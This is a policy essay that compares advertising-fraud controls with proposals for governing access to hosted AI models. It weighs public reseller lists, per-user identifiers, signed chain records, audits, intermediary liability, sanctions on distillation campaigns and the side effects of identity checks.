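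No federal law passed in 2026 appears to set general rules on who may use a hosted model. The closest bill is the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to technology covered by export controls. The House passed it in January 2026. Mayer Brown reported that it was still pending at the end of June, and it does not appear to have become law since.

The bill would remove one of the main objections to the June order, because BIS would no longer have to argue that remote access already counted as an export. BIS would still need to show that a hosted model was a controlled item, or that the bill covered it through the chips it runs on. It would also need to decide what providers must know about their users. If BIS again required providers to exclude every foreigner, they would face the same difficulty Anthropic did in June, especially with users who reached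 the model through somebody else's app.

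## What the advertising record implies for identity and provenance rules

Apps, aggregators and cloud platforms will have to carry out any rule about who may use a hosted model or what a reseller may call it. Advertising has nine years of experience with such rules. The table compares advertising cases with AI cases because the two industries mostly hide different things from different people.

| Hidden fact | Kept from | Who gains | Who can best check | Measured result |
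|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which website an ad slot belongs to | Advertisers | Counterfeiters | The buying platform, using ads.txt | In one test, 72% of unfiltered video spending went to counterfeiters, and none with a filter |
| Which unrelated sites share a seller ID | Advertisers | The low-quality site, and often the account's owner and the ad network | The ad network that issued the ID | 203 confirmed dark pools in one study; in another, warnings removed about 1% of pools |
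| How much each intermediary kept | Advertisers | Intermediaries with undisclosed fees | An auditor with both sides' records | Unexplained spending fell from 15% to 3%, probably mostly because of better records |
| Whether a person saw the ad | Advertisers | Sites and platforms that earn money from each view | The verification company | One tool labelled declared bots as human 17% of the time in one sample |
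| Who is behind a pooled AI account | The model's operator | The user and the transfer station | The transfer station | More than 80,000 relay servers, and prices around a tenth of the official rate |
| Which model wrote an answer | The user | The reseller | The model's operator | 11 of 24 resold endpoints failed a fingerprint test whose error rate is in dispute |
| Which developer is copying a model | The model's operator | The developer | Several providers together | Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to three developers |
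| Who is using a stolen API key | The operator and the key's owner | The thief and the thief's customers | The operator, with other companies' records | Microsoft named four people five months after the stolen keys stopped working |
| Who controls a verified account | The model's operator | Users whom the operator excludes | The operator, if it can get ownership records | No published figures on the abuse prevented |
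| Which users are foreign | The model's operator | Hardly anyone, since few users were hiding it | Whoever inspects their documents | No error rate, because Anthropic shut two models down for everybody |

In all four advertising cases, the advertiser lacks the information and can refuse to pay until someone provides it. In five of the six AI cases, the model's operator lacks the information, and its customer may be paying a reseller specifically to hide it from the operator.

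### Where the analogy fails

Publishers adopted ads.txt quickly because large buying platforms stopped buying from unauthorised sellers. AI users could put similar pressure on resellers, but only if they cared whether the reseller was authorised. A researcher who needs the real GPT-5 would care, but a programmer in Shanghai already knows her transfer station is unauthorised and uses it because authorised services won't serve her.

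A shared account passes every check in both industries. The ad exchange vets a real sports site, and the AI company verifies a real person with a working payment card. Further checks on the owner reveal nothing about the strangers who then use the account. In advertising, outsiders can look for shared seller IDs because ads.txt files are public, and academics found 26,100 suspected dark pools that way. Nobody outside the AI companies and their intermediaries could do the same for API keys.

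Publishing more information would not be a good solution either. An ads.txt file lists businesses that want to sell something, but a public list of Claude users would expose students and patients to anyone who wanted to know about them.

Advertising can also tolerate a higher error rate than AI can for its most dangerous requests. At the prices in the Methbot case, one fake ad view costs an advertiser little more than a cent, so a filter that stops 90% of fake views is a success. If an AI model could help somebody make a biological weapon, letting through one in ten requests for that help would be a serious failure. Most resold requests are far less dangerous, and a rule strict enough for the worst would be excessive for someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

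AI companies have one advantage over advertisers. CNAS points out that a transfer station can disguise the user's identity, location and habits, but has to send the prompt to the model to get an answer. A company that runs its own model can therefore refuse a dangerous request without knowing who sent it.

### A public list of authorised resellers

Evidence from online advertising supports a public list of resellers more strongly than five other requirements that AI companies or governments might adopt. Each AI company would publish the web address of every reseller it had approved and the models that reseller could sell. A user's software would check the address against this list before sending a request, much as an ad-buying platform checks a seller ID before bidding.

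The closest advertising result is the Guardian's test of its own ad space, in which every dollar spent through a filtered platform reached a legitimate seller. The test doesn't show that counterfeiters earned less overall or that listed sellers were honest. The 404bot scheme sold fake ad space through a listed seller, and a listed AI reseller could likewise substitute a cheaper model.

The list of authorised resellers should be easier to maintain than ads.txt, because only a few AI companies would have to write it, whereas several hundred thousand websites write their own ads.txt files. OpenAI already has to decide which services to approve, so publishing its decisions would take little extra work. The list would also need to cover resellers that buy through cloud platforms, or honest ones would look unauthorised.

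The list would be especially useful for research. Zhang and colleagues want researchers to disclose where they accessed a model, and a journal could check that address against the list in seconds. This check would have raised questions about the 187 papers linked to shadow APIs before other researchers relied on them.

AI companies should publish lists of approved resellers to protect customers from fake models, but a list won't reveal hidden users. A transfer station could buy access from an approved aggregator without ever appearing on the list.

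### End-user identifiers and the records behind them

An operator could require every intermediary to attach a lasting code for each user. Advertising's closest equivalent is the seller ID, and Vekaria and colleagues found about 20,900 pools whose IDs the exchange had not listed. This shows how poorly an identifier works when companies don't maintain the records behind it, but not what would happen if a supplier cut off companies with missing records.

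Approved services should still have to supply per-user codes, which let an operator block one student without blocking a whole homework app. But a dishonest service can invent the codes, and the useful information is in the intermediary's own records. CNAS notes that an aggregator holds the data linking a request to a customer but has no obligation to share it. The aggregator could keep that record for a fixed period and disclose it in response to a lawful demand, instead of sending names up the chain. Investigators would then know which company to ask, and Anthropic would not get a competitor's customer list.

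This wouldn't work for people who run the routing software themselves. CNAS gives the example of LiteLLM, a free program that anyone can install to send requests to many models. The user and the intermediary are then the same person, so no other company has records.

CNAS also wants AI developers, cloud companies and aggregators to share warning signs through a common database. It would work like the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members exchange digital fingerprints of terrorist material. Two companies that found the same fingerprint might discover a copying campaign without showing each other their customers' prompts. An ordinary hash changes completely when one word changes, so matching hashes would catch repeated templates more easily than reworded ones.

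Companies are cautious about such sharing partly because of competition law and the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about their customers. CNAS asks the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance stating that companies may share signals other than message content. That seems sensible, since the evidence of a campaign is often spread across several companies' records.

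### Signed chain records

Each intermediary could also add a signed entry to the request, so the operator could see the whole route. In advertising, the SupplyChain object serves a similar purpose, but only about a fifth of the offers captured on misinformation sites included one, and only about 4% led back to the right site. Vekaria and colleagues think advertisers could solve many of the problems the study found by using these records to trace ad space, but that depends on sellers filling them in correctly.

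Misinformation sites have unusual reasons to hide, so results from them don't show how well chain records work among ordinary companies. Nobody has measured what signatures would add either, because the industry doesn't seem to have released its system for signing offers.

Long chains are a problem even when most companies are truthful. Suppose, as an illustration, that a request passes through four intermediaries and each reports truthfully 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance of a complete and true chain is:

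0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

If four intermediaries each independently reported truthfully 90% of the time, about a third of the chains would contain at least one false or missing entry. To get 95% of chains right, each intermediary would have to report truthfully about 98.7% of the time. With only two intermediaries, each truthful 90% of the time, 81% of chains would be right.

In practice the errors would probably not be independent. The share of true chains could range from 60%, if the four companies' failures never overlapped, to 90%, if all four failed on the same requests. A user with something to hide would also look for the route least likely to produce a true chain, so the average would make the system look safer than it was.

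A company could still sign a false entry of its own, and a transfer station could discard everything it knew about the sender and submit the request as an ordinary customer. Signed records are therefore worth trying on short routes between approved companies, mainly to settle disputes about who forwarded what, but they are a poor way to find unauthorised resellers.

### Limits on resale

If long chains are hard to trace, an operator could limit their length or ban resale. In advertising, buyers prefer short chains, which gives ad networks a reason to pose as publishers, and researchers found 37 that did. Companies can easily evade a limit when they report their own role in the chain. This finding doesn't show how a limit would work if the supplier approved each account and checked how the customer used it.

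OpenAI does something like this for its most sensitive cybersecurity models. It hasn't published results, but the approach makes sense for models that could do serious damage, because few organisations need them and each one knows its own employees.

For general models, a ban would do more harm than good. It would close aggregators and make operating harder for thousands of apps. Transfer stations already operate without permission, so they would continue and might gain customers.

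### Independent audits

The British advertising audits are the closest precedent for checking an AI reseller's records. PwC's match rate rose from 12% to 58% once the industry had standardised its data, though neither audit showed that misconduct had fallen. The main lesson is that an AI company should use its contract with the reseller to set the format of the records and give auditors the right to see them, before anyone needs them.

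An auditor could check model provenance cheaply by buying access under an ordinary customer's name and running a fingerprint test, which can cost less than five cents. The auditor would have to repeat the test without warning and vary the questions so that the reseller could not recognize it.

Auditing users would take more work. The auditor could pick user codes at random and ask the reseller for the account and payment behind each one. If 5% of the codes were fake, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one fake (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). The reseller could invent accounts to match the codes, so the auditor should compare those accounts with the payment processor's statements.

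Certification alone would be much weaker, since an advertising company can apparently show ads to declared bots every day and remain certified. An AI audit should therefore test what the customer receives and who is using the account, as well as whether the reseller has a policy.

### Liability for the intermediary

None of the advertising studies tested legal liability. The nearest evidence is the experiment in which Vekaria and colleagues sent warnings without penalties. The ad networks that issue seller IDs responded best, although they fixed only a small share of the pools. This is some evidence for placing the duty on whoever issued the API key, but it doesn't show how ad networks would have responded to a fine.

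A fine might work better than a warning because it changes what the intermediary earns. Ad networks and aggregators lose income when they remove a customer, and liability would give them a reason to accept that loss.

But a company that was liable for every misuse would also have a reason to suspend anyone who looked suspicious. Consider an illustrative aggregator with a million accounts, of which 0.1% are illicit, as in the earlier example of distillation. Its software also detects 90% of the illicit accounts, but it wrongly flags 1% of the others instead of 0.1%:

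| | Illicit | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| All accounts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flagged accounts are illicit. If the aggregator suspended all of them, it would cut off 11 honest customers for every illicit one. Reviewing each account for 15 minutes would take about 2,700 hours, which a large company could have the staff for but a small one might not.

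The same software works much better on a group with a higher proportion of illicit accounts. Suppose all 1,000 illicit accounts were among 10,000 new accounts that had reached their usage limits on the first day. Screening only that group would flag 900 illicit accounts and 90 honest ones. Resellers would eventually learn to avoid the behaviour that defined the group, so the aggregator would have to keep changing how it defines the group.

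A good liability rule would penalise an intermediary for failing to keep records or ignoring a specific warning, not for every harmful request that got through. Such a rule would influence aggregators and cloud platforms, which have assets and a reputation to lose. It would do little about services like those in the CISPA audit, where individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

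### The case for punishing resellers and their customers

Several writers would leave honest intermediaries mostly alone and go after the people breaking the rules. Feldman and two co-authors argue in Lawfare that the US government already has the tools to act against resellers. CNAS thinks using fraudulent credentials to reach American models may be wire fraud and may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It also wants the Treasury Department to warn banks about transfer stations.

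Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) gives the most detailed plan. Its central argument is that a banned developer or proxy operator loses some accounts and keeps everything it has gained. Better detection can't change that, but penalties could. The plan has three stages:

1. The Commerce Department adds DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to its Entity List, which would require suppliers to get a licence before sending them controlled American technology.
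2. The president declares a national emergency over the copying of American models, which would allow sanctions on the executives and engineers involved and on the operators of proxy services.
3. If the copying continues, the government blocks the developers' assets and bars Americans from dealing with them.

At each stage the government would say what the companies had to do to have the penalties lifted. War on the Rocks usefully suggests punishing only industrial-scale fraud and leaving distillation itself alone, since much of the AI industry uses it. That would help answer the objection that American companies are condemning a technique they use themselves.

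In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubts that any of this will work. He argues that resale is so profitable that sellers will adapt to anything short of a complete ban. He also doubts that the government is willing to act. It had planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List in June 2026, but held back to avoid worsening relations with Beijing.

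There is evidence for both parts of his argument. CNAS found that the reseller CloseAI listed a "ban cost" among its normal operating expenses. Just Security concedes that charges against people in China would be hard to enforce, and that Chinese technology companies have formed new subsidiaries within weeks of an addition to the Entity List. The list may not even stop an American company from answering a listed reseller's requests, because the Commerce Department has not normally treated API access as an export.

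A business that can afford to replace banned accounts may still not survive losing its servers or payment cards, so the failure of account bans is only weak evidence that sanctions would fail. Sanctions would probably have little direct effect on a small seller who takes yuan through WeChat and has no American assets, but they could scare off the seller's foreign suppliers.

The case for penalties is stronger against large customers. Alibaba has American investors and operations, and it can't abandon its name as easily as a Taobao shop can. Uren also considers action against specific companies more promising, if the government is willing to take it.

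### The case for regulating the whole market

The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) argues that penalising named companies will always be too slow. When governments restricted spyware exports, vendors set up subsidiaries in other countries. The Israeli company QuaDream used one to reach European customers. Staff and founders also moved to new companies after the old ones attracted attention.

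AI companies' customers can do the same, sometimes legally. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Export law didn't forbid this, so prosecutors would have had nothing to charge. The Council proposes extending ownership disclosure and "Know Your Vendor" checks to every AI reseller and business customer, tracking individuals who move between companies, and getting allied governments to adopt similar rules.

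Advertising offers some support for broad disclosure, since researchers found hidden intermediaries by comparing different networks' files. They could have missed the contradictions if only a few networks had disclosed theirs. But some of those files listed sellers under facebook.com with no sign that anyone had checked, so ownership disclosure will be unreliable unless somebody verifies it.

The Commerce Department's November rule on data centres shows how hard it is to stop thinking in terms of countries. It treats a subsidiary according to its ultimate parent, as the Atlantic Council would want. But Morrison Foerster reports that it also adds chip licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. A company could try to avoid those requirements by using a country that isn't on the list.

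Governments can also suspend market-wide rules for diplomatic reasons. The Atlantic Council recommends building on the Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. According to Just Security, the government had suspended that rule until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

### Whether identity checks create their own black market

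Qian's objection to any plan that relies on more identity checks is that each new barrier makes access more expensive, and somebody then makes money by getting around it. China's internet censorship created a market for VPNs, and she sees the same pattern in the trade in verified Claude accounts, with added harm to the people whose faces it uses. A terrorist could plausibly use the same services as a hobbyist, so the checks might inconvenience the hobbyist without stopping the terrorist.

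The advertising record conflicts most directly with the Atlantic Council's proposal. If every reseller had to identify its customers, demand for front companies and borrowed identities could grow. Sanctions create less of this demand, though they give resellers more reason to hide their owners.

Qian used Claude in mainland China through a VPN without being asked for ID, so Anthropic's selective checks can miss people. But the checks do seem to hinder some sellers, since some people pay others to pass them.

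How much identity checks hinder sellers depends on how long a verified account lasts. Suppose a seller pays $30 for someone's identity, about the top price for iris scans in the Worldcoin trade. If the account carries $2,000 of usage before Anthropic suspends it, the check adds 1.5 cents to the cost of each dollar of usage, which customers now buy for about 14 cents. If Anthropic suspends it after $200, the check adds 15 cents and roughly doubles the price. This example is hypothetical, but it shows why an identity check needs fast detection to have much effect.

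Faster suspensions would also lead sellers to recruit more people, at least until higher prices drove enough customers away. AI companies can avoid some of this harm by asking for face checks only where the danger justifies them. For the most dangerous models, they can approve organisations and specific users, as OpenAI does. They can rely more on refusing harmful requests for everything else.

Prices could help settle the disagreement between Uren and the supporters of sanctions. If the government sanctioned a large reseller and the price of resold Claude access returned to its earlier level within weeks, Uren would probably be right about how easily the market adapts. If the price stayed much higher for months, and fingerprint tests showed that sellers were still supplying the real model, the case for sanctions would be much stronger.
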